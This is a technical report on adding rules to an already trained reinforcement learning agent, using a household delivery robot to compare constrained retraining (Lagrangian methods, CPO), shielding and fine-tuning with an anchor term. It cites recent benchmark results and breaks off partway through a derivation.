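# Adding constraints to a trained reinforcement learning agent: retraining, shielding and changing user preferences

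## Changing what a trained agent may do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and chooses an available action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a single number, the reward. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Researchers often give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, the return is a plain sum.

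An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In a small problem, the policy can be a table with one row for each state. Larger problems need a neural network, whose numerical parameters determine how it turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. Training changes those parameters over many episodes to raise the expected return, which is the average return over all the ways an episode may turn out. Developers then usually freeze the policy and deploy the agent.

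Suppose a robot carries a parcel from the hall of a house to the study. It receives a reward of 20 on delivery and loses 1 for every step. It can take three routes.

| Route | Steps | Steps in the kitchen | Steps in the bedroom | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 4 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Bedroom | 8 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Garden | 12 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The trained policy goes through the kitchen, since the reward does not distinguish kitchen steps from others. The owner then asks that the robot stay out of the kitchen, which lowers the best possible return from 16 to 12. Any method that enforces this rule loses at least those 4 points, and it can lose more, for instance by sending the robot through the garden or leaving it stuck in the hall.

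### Why the request comes late

Requests to restrict where a robot may go are common. Samsung's *How to Set a No-go Zone for Your Jet Bot* (2022) explains how owners of a robot vacuum can block off entire rooms, or areas where it gets stuck on cables or might meet a pet. This change is easy for a robot that plans its route on a stored map, because the room can be removed from the map and the route planned again. But a trained policy may have no map to edit. Its turn towards the kitchen results from many parameters acting together, none of which represents the kitchen.

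In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) doubt that developers can foresee every rule and train for it in a finite training phase. They call the usual practice "train-then-fix": developers train an agent, freeze it, and train it again once performance has dropped. This worked well enough for AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, because the rules of Go don't change. In open-ended use, conditions change in four ways: the agent's own actions alter its surroundings, the surroundings also change by themselves, situations arise that training never contained, and people change the goals. The paper's examples of changed goals are shifting priorities among stakeholders, new regulations and updated safety constraints.

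The kitchen request changes the agent's goal, and the paper offers the least evidence about this kind of change. Of its three cases, the code-completion system Cursor Tab mostly has to cope with unfamiliar code, Lyft's ride-matching system with the effects of its own assignments, and robots trained in simulation with physics that differs from the simulator's. The paper does not rate changing goals as the main difficulty in any of them. Its remedy also suits the kitchen request poorly. Behdin and colleagues want agents to keep learning from the reward they receive in use, but an agent can't learn from an owner's request this way until someone writes it into the reward or a cost.

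Papers on constraints give more direct examples, but as motivation, without measuring how often such changes happen. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) mentions a robot that someone moves to another position, power grids in which plants open or go offline, and work rosters that change as people join or acquire skills. The typical case in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) is a robot in an unfamiliar building. Its sensors detect obstacles only at close range, so the places it must avoid change as it moves. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) adds broken actuators, revised missions and a low battery that makes a visit to the charging station urgent.

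### A hard rule, a cost limit or a preference

A robot's owner may say "Stay out of the kitchen" without explaining why, and the instruction can mean different things depending on the reason. There may be a toddler on the kitchen floor, the owner may want to reduce wear on the tiles, or the owner may find the robot a nuisance while cooking.

When the toddler is on the floor, the request is a hard rule, meaning that it must hold at every step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) expresses such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds now, next, always or eventually. The paper defines a safety rule as one whose violations can always be detected after a finite number of steps and can't be undone by anything that happens later. A rule may be as simple as "never in the kitchen", or it may concern a sequence of events.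 One of the paper's examples requires a valve to stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens.

Worn tiles call for a limit on expected cost. Here a second signal, the cost, counts the unwanted events, and the designer sets the most of it that is allowed on average. The usual formal setting is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent's task: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and the rewards. The constrained version asks for the policy that solves

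maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t, R is the reward, C the cost and b the cost limit. The sign Σ adds up the steps of an episode, and E takes the average over the episodes that the policy produces. Each further constraint adds one more inequality.

A limit on average cost allows exceptions. Suppose every kitchen step costs 1, γ stays at 1, and the limit is an average of one kitchen step per delivery. The best policy then takes the kitchen route half the time and the bedroom route otherwise. Its expected cost is half of 2, exactly the limit, and its expected return is 14, which is 2 better than never entering the kitchen. This trade is sensible if the limit is there to protect the tiles, but unacceptable if it is there to protect a toddler. In theory, a limit of zero is equivalent to the hard rule, because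 costs that are never negative can average zero only if positive costs occur with probability zero. With a limit above zero, the two differ, and enforcing a hard rule where the designer wanted a limit can rule out the best policy. *ProSh* (2025), which proposes a shielding method for cost limits, opens with a small decision problem whose best solution uses an action that a classic hard-rule shield would block.

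The cook who finds the robot a nuisance has a preference, a wish that ranks permitted behaviours and may give way to other wishes. For self-driving cars, Alshiekh and colleagues put keeping to the lane, stopping at red lights and obeying the speed limit in the logical specification, and leave the driver's preference for a quick or smooth ride to learning. A preference has a strength, which can be written as a numerical penalty. Suppose the kitchen is forbidden, while the bedroom is permitted but the owner would rather the robot stayed out of it. With a penalty of 1 for each of the three bedroom steps, the bedroom route is worth 12 − 3 = 9, still more than the garden route's 8, so the robot should keep using it. With a penalty of 2 per step, the bedroom route is worth 6, so the robot should go through the garden.

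### What counts as real time

A change happens in real time if it takes effect within the agent's next few decisions. This report counts decisions rather than seconds because agents decide at very different rates. Behdin and colleagues report that Cursor Tab needs 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a new version of its policy and collect the data for the next update, which is very quick for training. A robot that takes one step per second would take 5,400 to 7,200 steps in that time. A program that draws up a staff roster once a week, however, could train overnight and still apply a new rule to its next decision.

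Corsi and colleagues designed shields that adjust to newly discovered obstacles. In a robot navigation task, the shields took a few minutes to prepare and then between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. That is fast enough for a slow robot but not for a car at speed.

### Two answers to the kitchen request

Constrained reinforcement learning adds the rule by retraining the robot. The developers attach a cost of 1 to every step in the kitchen, set the cost limit at or near zero, and run a training algorithm to search for the policy with the highest return within that limit. Girstl and colleagues test their methods on a similarly designed maze, in which the agent incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside a marked cell. If training succeeds, the robot heads for the bedroom from the start and collects its 12 points, and no separate component has to check each action. Until then,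 the robot must either stand idle or keep crossing the kitchen under the old policy. Girstl and colleagues, who propose a faster alternative, trace this problem to the formula above, which treats the cost function as fixed. A new constraint, such as next month's rule about the bedroom, therefore means retraining from scratch even if the reward has not changed.

Shielded reinforcement learning leaves the policy unchanged and puts a component, the shield, between the policy and the motors. The shield lets permitted actions through and replaces the others. When the robot reaches the kitchen door and the policy proposes to go in, the shield substitutes a step that follows the rule. This works from the first delivery after installation, but developers must first build the shield from the rule and a model of the relevant surroundings. A conventional shield also enforces one fixed requirement, as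 Corsi and colleagues point out, so a different requirement means recomputing the shield. Anand and colleagues distinguish shields that act during training from shields that developers add at deployment. Only the latter suit a robot that is already trained, because changing the rule under a training-time shield means recomputing the policy. The rule also covers only the kitchen, not the parcel, so the shield doesn't have to choose steps that lead to the study. The robot may follow the rule while moving around the hall without delivering the parcel, and its return falls by 1 with every step.

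Neither line of work began with learning agents. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) studied how a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, can minimise one cost while keeping the others within set bounds. The table of contents on Routledge's website lists topics typical of operations research, including linear programs, dynamic programming and the control of a single-server queue.

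Shields come from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) used them to provide guarantees for circuits too complex to verify in full. Its example is a traffic-light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The shield monitors the controller's output and changes it only when needed to enforce these rules, and then as little as possible. Two years later, Alshiekh and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning and called it shielded learning. Their shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or checks the action after the agent has chosen it.

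### What "repair" refers to

A shield corrects an agent's actions but does not repair its policy, although descriptions of shielding often use words like "correct" and "repair" that can suggest it does. In Bloem and colleagues' work, the shield corrects a circuit's output signal and leaves the circuit unchanged. Alshiekh and colleagues consider it a great advantage that a shield placed after the agent works even when the policy is fixed. They add that if the agent keeps learning behind such a shield, its final policy may still include unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on.

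*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) uses "repair" differently, to mean finding new parameters for a policy so that a separate safety controller rarely has to intervene. Its simplest procedure treats each intervention as an example of the right action in that state and trains the policy on these examples. If the safety controller still intervenes afterwards, the repair has only partly succeeded. In *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the system repairs the shield's own specification, rewriting it during use when the environment breaks the assumptions on which the designers built the shield.

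An override occurs when the shield replaces one of the policy's actions. Policy repair changes the policy itself so that it breaks a requirement less often or needs fewer overrides. Overrides alone do not repair the policy. Even if the shield has kept a delivery robot out of the kitchen a thousand times, the robot will go through the kitchen on its next delivery if someone switches the shield off.

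## Retraining under a new constraint

To retrain the delivery robot, its developers first state the owner's request as a constrained Markov decision process. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and J_Cᵢ(π) for the expected total of its i-th cost. With m costs and limits b₁ to b_m, the earlier formula becomes

maximise J_R(π)  subject to  J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m

If a problem has few states and the developers know all its transition probabilities, linear programming gives the exact answer, as Achiam, Held and colleagues point out in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). The robot's choice among three routes is small enough for this. Suppose the owner allows an average of at most 0.5 kitchen steps per delivery, with γ at 1, and let x_K, x_B and x_G be the shares of deliveries that go through the kitchen, the bedroom and the garden. The problem becomes

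maximise 16x_K + 12x_B + 8x_G  subject to  2x_K ≤ 0.5  and  x_K + x_B + x_G = 1

Each delivery through the kitchen takes two kitchen steps, so x_K can't exceed 0.25. The other deliveries should go through the bedroom, the better of the two remaining routes. The best expected return is therefore 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 12 = 13.

As before, the limit applies only to the average. One delivery in four still spends two steps in the kitchen, which is four times the limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes this formulation and six others, several of them stricter. One bounds the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode. That probability can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit of 0.5 on the average ensures only that the robot enters the kitchen in at most half its deliveries.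 Another formulation requires the total cost to stay within the limit in every episode, with probability 1. A limit of 0.5 then rules out the kitchen route, because one trip has a cost of 2, and the return falls to 12.

### The training loop

Larger problems need trial and error. Developers can code the kitchen cost of 1 per step in only a few lines. The games company Ubisoft recommends yes-or-no costs of this kind in its presentation of *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022). Developers only need to detect the event, and after rescaling they can read the limit as a frequency. For instance, they can let a game character jump up to 10% of the time without guessing how many points to deduct for each jump.

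Training then repeats four steps.

1. The current policy runs for many episodes, usually in a simulator, while the program records states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Two estimators, known as critics, learn from these records. One predicts the reward still to come from a given state, the other the cost still to come. With their help the program works out each action's advantage: how much more reward, or cost, followed from it than the policy averages in that state. Call the two advantages A_R and A_C.
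3. The policy's parameters change slightly, so that actions with a high A_R become more likely and actions with a high A_C less likely.
4. The price of a unit of cost, the multiplier λ, goes up if the recorded episodes exceeded the limit and down if they stayed below it.

Most studies end retraining after a fixed number of steps. The developers then test the final policy on new episodes and freeze it. The two main families of methods differ in how they find the weight given to cost relative to reward in step 3.

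### Lagrangian training

Lagrangian methods fold the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − b)

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) states the resulting problem as a minimum over λ ≥ 0 of the maximum over policies. While the cost exceeds b, a higher λ makes L smaller, so the minimisation raises λ until the policy that maximises L meets the constraint. The Critics, the policy and the multiplier λ are all learned at once, at three different speeds, which makes the problem hard to optimise.

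PPO-Lagrangian is the most common version. It takes step 3 from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, and feeds it the combined advantage A_R − λA_C in place of A_R. PPO compares each recorded action's new probability with its old one and ignores any further gain once the ratio leaves a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. One batch of episodes therefore can't push the policy very far. The multiplier then follows the rule

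λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C(π) − b))

where α is a step size.

In the example, the right multiplier is 2. With a penalty of λ per kitchen step, the kitchen route is worth 16 − 2λ and the bedroom route is worth 12, so the two are equal at λ = 2. The owner can also use the multiplier to calculate how much return they would gain by relaxing the limit. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 kitchen steps would increase the best return by 0.2, from 13 to 13.2.

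Knowing the right λ, however, does not determine what the robot should do. At λ = 2, every mixture of the kitchen and bedroom routes has the same value, including taking the kitchen every time. Only the limit itself determines that 25% of trips should go through the kitchen. Training can therefore oscillate around this mixture. Suppose α is 0.5, λ starts at 0, and the robot always learns the best single route for the current λ, taking the kitchen when there is a tie.

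| λ | Best route | Kitchen steps | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Kitchen | 2 | +0.75 |
| 0.75 | Kitchen | 2 | +0.75 |
| 1.5 | Kitchen | 2 | +0.75 |
| 2.25 | Bedroom | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | Kitchen | 2 | +0.75 |
| 2.75 | Bedroom | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2.5 | Bedroom | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2.25 | Bedroom | 0 | −0.25 |

After the last row, λ returns to 2.0 and keeps cycling through 2.0, 2.75, 2.5 and 2.25. The robot uses the kitchen in one of every four rounds, so the average over the cycle is exactly the limit of 0.5. But no single policy in the cycle is the one the developers want. The policy at λ = 2.0 always goes through the kitchen, at four times the limit, and the other three never do, which loses a point of return. The owner gets whichever of these policies is current when training stops.

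Real training is less abrupt, because the policy changes only a little at each update and can settle on a mixture. But the Lagrange multiplier still lags behind the policy. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same alternation, in which the multiplier stays too low for too long and then overshoots, and the policy swings from violations to excessive caution. Some theoretical algorithms avoid the problem. According to *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025), Müller and colleagues (2024) proved that the last policy of their method converges, so violations in some rounds can't be offset by caution in others. PPO-Lagrangian has no such proof, and the survey by Wachi and colleagues lists it without a guarantee of either optimality or safety, during training or after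 it.

Much research has tried to make the multiplier more stable. The ordinary rule adjusts it using only the excess cost accumulated over time, which control engineers call integral control. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) added a term for the present excess and another for how fast the cost is changing, so that the multiplier can react before a violation has lasted long. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a method, tested only in simulation, that uses a controller to estimate disturbances and compensate for them. It treats both earlier rules as special cases.

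The initial value of the multiplier λ also matters. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial value of 1,000 on two simple tasks. The agents satisfied the constraints, but their returns could be much lower. In a vehicle-control problem, *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports that initial values between 4 and 6 made PPO-Lagrangian follow its path less accurately without making it much safer. The paper's explanation is that λ multiplies the cost term in every policy update, so a sharp rise in λ after a violation also makes the updates very large. All the models in that study come from a single random seed, so the exact range deserves little weight.

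Under a hard rule, the limit is zero, so the excess J_C(π) − 0 is never negative and the multiplier λ can rise but never fall. This does no harm in the example, because λ rises from 0 to 1, 2 and then 3, the robot switches to the bedroom, and λ stays at 3. But a neural network policy that explores at random keeps some small chance of stepping into the kitchen, and every such step raises λ further. The usual theory also doesn't cover a limit of zero. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) gives as a standard assumption that some policy stays strictly below every limit, but no robot can spend fewer than zero steps in the kitchen.

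### Constrained policy optimization

At best, Lagrangian training guarantees that the agent will satisfy its constraints only at the end of training. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) for cases where the agent should also satisfy them during training, such as when a robot arm learns on a factory floor with people nearby.

CPO has no slowly moving multiplier. At each update it solves a small optimisation problem of its own: among the policies close to the present one, find the one with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost is within the limit. "Close" means that the two policies give similar probabilities to actions, as measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which may not exceed a small number δ. This neighbourhood is the trust region. For a change Δ in the policy's parameters, the problem is approximately

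maximise g_Rᵀ Δ  subject to  J_C(π) − b + g_Cᵀ Δ ≤ 0  and  ½ Δᵀ H Δ ≤ δ

Here g_R and g_C are the gradients of return and cost, which give the direction in which each grows fastest, and the matrix H measures how quickly the policy's action probabilities change as its parameters do. The solution has the form

Δ = (1/η) H⁻¹ (g_R − ν g_C)

where η sets the length of the step and ν is once again a price on cost. The difference from PPO-Lagrangian is that CPO computes ν afresh at every update, choosing the value that should bring the very next policy within the limit. The program then checks the proposed step against the recorded episodes and shortens it until the estimated cost complies. If the present policy is so far over the limit that no nearby policy would comply, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only reduces the cost.

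The guarantee concerns how far one update can overshoot. If CPO solves its problem exactly, the new policy satisfies

J_C(π_new) ≤ b + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The bound is loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of ε is about 1,400, so an ε of only 0.1 allows an overshoot of 140. Yet if no step costs more than 1, no policy's discounted cost can exceed 100, and the bound then rules out nothing. Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that would keep to the limits at every step, provided the first policy did, but with discount factors close to 1 its steps may be very small. They chose larger steps and accepted the weaker guarantee.

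In practice, CPO uses linear approximations and sampled estimates, which the proof does not cover. As a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues therefore added to the cost a learned prediction of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. Wachi and colleagues say that CPO has no theoretical guarantee of safety or optimality. That is fair for CPO as implemented, although there is a theorem for the idealised update.

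The 2017 experiments were nonetheless encouraging. Simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a narrower safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs, with one constraint in each task. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there. A method with an ordinary multiplier usually met the limit by the end of training, but it overshot and undershot along the way. In one task, a four-legged robot trained this way stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. The multiplier was then too low to keep the faster robot within the limit, and it couldn't increase quickly enough. With a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier, the same robot had very high costs at a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward at a penalty of 5.

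CPO and PPO-Lagrangian do less well in later comparisons. In *SteinGate* (2026), CPO's cost stays near or above the limit for much of training, and PPO-Lagrangian's stays above it. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), both mostly comply, but their costs fluctuate more around the limit than those of the method proposed there. Both papers use the older algorithms as baselines for their own methods, so the baselines may not have been tuned carefully.

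### A second limit changes the price of the first

Suppose the robot has learned the ideal policy for the kitchen limit, and the owner now asks for an average of at most 0.5 bedroom steps as well. A bedroom trip takes three bedroom steps, so at most one delivery in six can go that way. A quarter can still use the kitchen, and the remaining seven in twelve must go through the garden. The expected return falls from 13 to

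16/4 + 12/6 + 8 × 7/12 = 10.67

The kitchen limit has not changed, but its multiplier has to double. For the robot to mix all three routes, they must be worth the same after subtracting each route's cost times its multiplier. The garden is worth 8, so the kitchen multiplier must satisfy 16 − 2λ = 8, which gives 4, and the bedroom multiplier must satisfy 12 − 3λ = 8, which gives 4/3. A multiplier measures how much the agent gives up to avoid one unit of cost. Before the change, a robot that avoided the kitchen could make a bedroom trip worth 12 instead. Now its alternative is the garden, so it gives up more by avoiding the kitchen, and the multiplier is higher.

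If the developers keep the old kitchen penalty of 2 and add a bedroom penalty of 4/3, the kitchen route is worth 12 and the other two routes are worth 8 each, so the robot goes through the kitchen on every delivery. It meets the new bedroom limit but exceeds the kitchen limit, which it used to meet, by a factor of four.

Other parts of the old training go out of date along with the multiplier. There is no critic for bedroom cost, because the original task didn't require one. The old policy doesn't need to cross the garden and may not have learned to do it well. Records from the first training run could provide some of the missing information if they include the robot's position, but they describe the routes that earlier policies took. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of practical planning problems, found that Lagrangian methods that learn from stored experience balanced reward and violations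 less consistently than others, and suggests that costs estimated from old data may not fit the current policy. Developers can start from the old policy's parameters rather than random ones, but they still have to run the training loop again.

Even changing the value of an existing limit requires a new policy. If the owner relaxes the kitchen limit from 0.5 to 0.8, with no limit on the bedroom, the correct Lagrange multiplier is still 2, but the kitchen's share of deliveries should rise from 25% to 40%. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35 in *CRAX*, a benchmark for constrained methods. PPO-Lagrangian adapted to each limit, and tightening the limit by 10 reduced return far more than loosening it by 10 increased it. Theory predicts the direction of this asymmetry, because the best achievable return is a concave function of the limit. As the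 limit tightens, the best policy first drops the behavior that adds the least return for the amount of the limit it uses.

### Many limits at once

With several constraints, Lagrangian training uses a critic and a multiplier for each cost, and subtracts every cost, weighted by its multiplier, from the reward advantage. Lim and Yoo explain that the corrections for two constraints may point in opposite directions and cancel, leaving the policy almost unchanged, or point in the same direction and add up to too large a step. The delivery robot could have the first problem. Its kitchen cost pushes it towards the bedroom and its bedroom cost pushes it towards the kitchen, but neither directly pushes it towards the garden, which would satisfy both constraints.

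Near-duplicate constraints cause a different problem. Suppose the owner adds a limit on tile wear that counts the same kitchen steps as the existing constraint. Then only the sum of the two multipliers affects the robot, and the data don't determine how to divide it between them. In CPO-style methods, which solve for all the multipliers together, nearly parallel constraint gradients make the equations ill-conditioned, so tiny errors in the estimates produce large changes in the solution. Achiam and colleagues formulated CPO for any number of constraints but tested it with only one.

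Lim and Yoo's method, LOCU, first drops constraints that can't become binding within the trust region. It then converts the gradients of the reward and the remaining costs into perpendicular directions before solving for the update. In their tests, simulated vehicles had to follow a circle while respecting a boundary and a speed limit. With both limits in place, PPO-Lagrangian couldn't follow the circle reliably. In a harder task, the two-legged robot Cassie had six limits, on balance, height, foot timing, speed, contact with hazards and energy. Body tilt and height began at roughly 30 times their limits. A trust-region method without the conversion directed much of its correction at constraints on which it had little effect, and almost none at those that needed it most. The numerical solver reported trouble in only 2 of about 24,900 updates, which suggests that the equations themselves caused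 the problem, not the solver.

On the circle tasks with tighter or duplicated limits, LOCU met every limit and lost around 21% of its return. The other methods lost between 13% and 49% and often broke limits. There is no proof that LOCU converges to the best policy. Its main computation grows in proportion to the number of constraints, because each one needs its own gradient and a computationally heavy correction of that gradient by H⁻¹. Parallel computation can offset part of the added time.

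Constraints can also keep an agent from learning its task. Ubisoft's researchers trained an agent to reach a goal under five constraints, including staying out of lava and not running out of energy. With ordinary Lagrange multipliers, the agent became so cautious that it never learned to reach the goal. The researchers fixed this by adding a required success rate as another constraint, so that the agent kept an incentive to make progress on the task while it was still looking for a policy that satisfied the other constraints.

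Some sets of limits are impossible to meet. If the robot's owner also capped garden steps at an average of 6, the three routes together could carry only 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/2 = 11/12 of the deliveries. A robot that had to deliver every parcel would break at least one limit, and the ordinary update would keep raising the multipliers forever. The Ubisoft method rescales the multipliers so that they add up to 1, which keeps the updates to a reasonable size. The limits would still be incompatible, so the owner would have to decide which one to give up.

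Setting a separate limit for each kind of unwanted event can work better than limiting their combined cost, though a single limit may seem simpler. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the two designs on a task in which a simulated car must reach goals among hazards and fragile vases. With a separate critic, multiplier and limit for each kind of event, one setting of the limits achieved a return of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45. The version with one combined cost achieved a return of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2. Separate limits also let the designer relax one limit at a time. Relaxing only the hazard limit raised the hazard cost from 2.66 to 5.89.

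Keeping a multiplier for each constraint is impractical when the collection is very large. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* proposes algorithms that never list the constraints. They need only a procedure that can optimise over the collection, for instance by finding the constraint that the current policy violates most. This helps when the constraints share a common structure, for example when a designer wants fair treatment for every combination of several group memberships. A household's assorted requests may have no such structure.

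### Budgets, violations and returns in recent studies

CRAX gives the broadest recent measurements. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven constrained algorithms, and PPO without constraints, on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. They repeated each 500-million-step run with ten random seeds. They count a policy as safe if its average cost per episode stays below 25. The seven algorithms include FOCOPS but not CPO. FOCOPS is a later algorithm that, like CPO, keeps each update close to the old policy.

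PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level, more than any other algorithm. FOCOPS was safe in 83%, PPO-Lagrangian with Stooke and colleagues' controller in 79%, and P3O, which steadily raises a penalty while the agent is over the limit, in 71%. But P3O had the highest return of any safe policy in eight combinations, FOCOPS in six and PPO-Lagrangian in two. The following examples, given as return / cost, show the range of results.

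| Task and level | PPO, no limit | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, 1 | 36.6 / 100.4 | 34.3 / 24.9 | 37.2 / 25.1 |
| Point Push, 1 | 64.5 / 227.7 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 64.3 / 24.4 |
| Humanoid Velocity, 1 | 5,376 / 1,153 | 2,443 / 12.0 | 228 / 3.1 |
| Spider Lift, 3 | 15.6 / 135.9 | 0.0 / 1.4 | 0.0 / 1.3 |

In Point Goal, where the agent moves between goals among hazards, complying with the constraint barely reduced the return. In Point Push, where the agent pushes a block to a goal, PPO-Lagrangian lost more than half the return and FOCOPS lost almost none, so the loss came from the algorithm and not from the limit. In the hardest version of Spider Lift, a six-legged robot must walk with four legs off the ground. Both algorithms kept the cost near zero there but earned no return. A safety score alone would rate these policies as successes even though they fail at the task.

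Final scores also don't include violations during training. On Humanoid Velocity, P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself. On every task where either version of PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit, the version with the added controller exceeded it less, which supports Stooke and colleagues' case for the controller. Violations during training are harmless in a simulator but matter a great deal if the robot trains in the owner's house. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that physical systems often need separate safeguards during training and in use.

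Results from shorter training are more mixed. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports that on a different task with a limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 40.1 after one million steps and 43.0 after two million. But when Tomilin and colleagues ran a walking task for two million steps on two benchmarks, PPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed around 25 on both. The training time needed to comply evidently depends on the task, and no study offers a rule for predicting it.

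In the vision–language study, a much lower average cost in training brought no measurable reduction in catastrophes in testing. After two million steps, the study's own method had an average training cost of 25.6, compared with 43.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. In 200 test episodes, catastrophes occurred in 11.3% of cases with the new method and 12.5% with PPO-Lagrangian, a difference too small to detect. The training and test results aren't directly comparable, because the agents acted partly at random in training but always took their preferred action in testing.

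Longer training can make an agent violate a constraint more often. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained a Lagrangian agent to decide how long to wait between control signals. The best version saved during training broke the safety condition in 7.95% of cases on a simulated pendulum and 35.40% on a quadrotor. By the end of training, those rates had risen to 43.49% and 59.35%, though the pendulum results varied enormously between runs. Developers who retrain a policy should therefore save versions during training and test each against the constraint, since the last one may not be the best.

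Training time depends heavily on the simulator. Tomilin and colleagues' software ran 500 million steps of ordinary PPO on a simple arm-reaching task in 13 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Safety-Gymnasium, an older and widely used benchmark, ran at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second on the same hardware, so the simulation alone would take 7 to 46 hours. One run is seldom enough, because results depend on PPO's settings and vary between runs. Changing one setting, the width of the band that limits each update, raised PPO-Lagrangian's return on Point Push from 25 to 81. On three of the eight tasks, the average return and cost were still uncertain by about 30% after ten runs. A real robot that takes one step per second would need almost 16 years for 500 million steps and 23 days for two million. Retraining for the kitchen rule is therefore practical only in a simulated house that includes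 the kitchen.

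## Fine-tuning the old policy instead of starting again

Most of what the delivery robot has learned, such as steering, following a corridor and finding the study, has nothing to do with the kitchen. Retraining from random parameters discards these skills, while fine-tuning keeps them because training continues from the old policy's parameters. The developers collect episodes that show the new cost, including some in which the robot avoids the kitchen. They then train on these episodes with a penalty for kitchen steps and an added term in the objective, called the anchor, that discourages large changes from the old policy. Before deployment, they test whether the robot follows the kitchen rule and still does what the old policy did well, such as crossing the garden or stopping at the top of the stairs.

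Collecting the episodes can be awkward. Suppose the old policy still explores a little and takes the kitchen route in 96% of deliveries, the bedroom in 3% and the garden in 1%. To record 100 deliveries that avoid the kitchen, the developers need to run about 2,500, which include about 4,800 steps on the kitchen floor. At one step per second, the deliveries would take almost three hours. Using logs from before the request, or a simulator, would spare the owner both the wait and the kitchen visits.

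### Forgetting

A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so fine-tuning the robot to avoid the kitchen can also change what it does at the stairs. If the new episodes contain no stairs, the training data won't correct any mistakes it makes there. Researchers call a severe loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, tested the effect of fine-tuning in small grid worlds. In one of them, Frozen Lake, the agent must cross ice to a goal without falling into holes. They trained policies on one 4×4 map, fine-tuned them with PPO on a second map with holes in different places, and tested them again on the first. The network's input included a label for the map, so it could in principle have behaved differently on each.

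All the fine-tuned policies solved the second map. When tested on the first map again, they still chose a safe move in 88% of the states where some move led into a hole. But only 10% of episodes avoided the holes, and none reached the goal. One bad move on the agent's usual path is enough to make every episode fail, so developers should test whole episodes as well as single states.

Elastic weight consolidation, a common remedy for forgetting, penalises changes to each parameter according to how much the old task depends on it. With this penalty, the agent avoided the holes in 60% of episodes on the first map and reached the goal in 30%. The penalty is only one term in the objective, so a large enough reward on the new task can outweigh it.

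### How firmly to anchor the policy

An anchor can also act on the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters. Let qᵢ be the old probability of route i, pᵢ the new one, cᵢ the total penalty on that route and β the anchor strength. The developers choose the new probabilities to maximise

−Σ pᵢ cᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The first term is the expected penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which CPO also uses for its trust region. It is zero when the new probabilities equal the old ones and grows as they move apart. The objective omits the delivery reward because it relies on the old probabilities to reflect what the robot learned about reward.

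The probabilities must add up to 1, so the robot can make one route more likely only by making another less likely. At the best solution no such shift helps, which means that the derivative of the objective,

−cᵢ − β ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) − β

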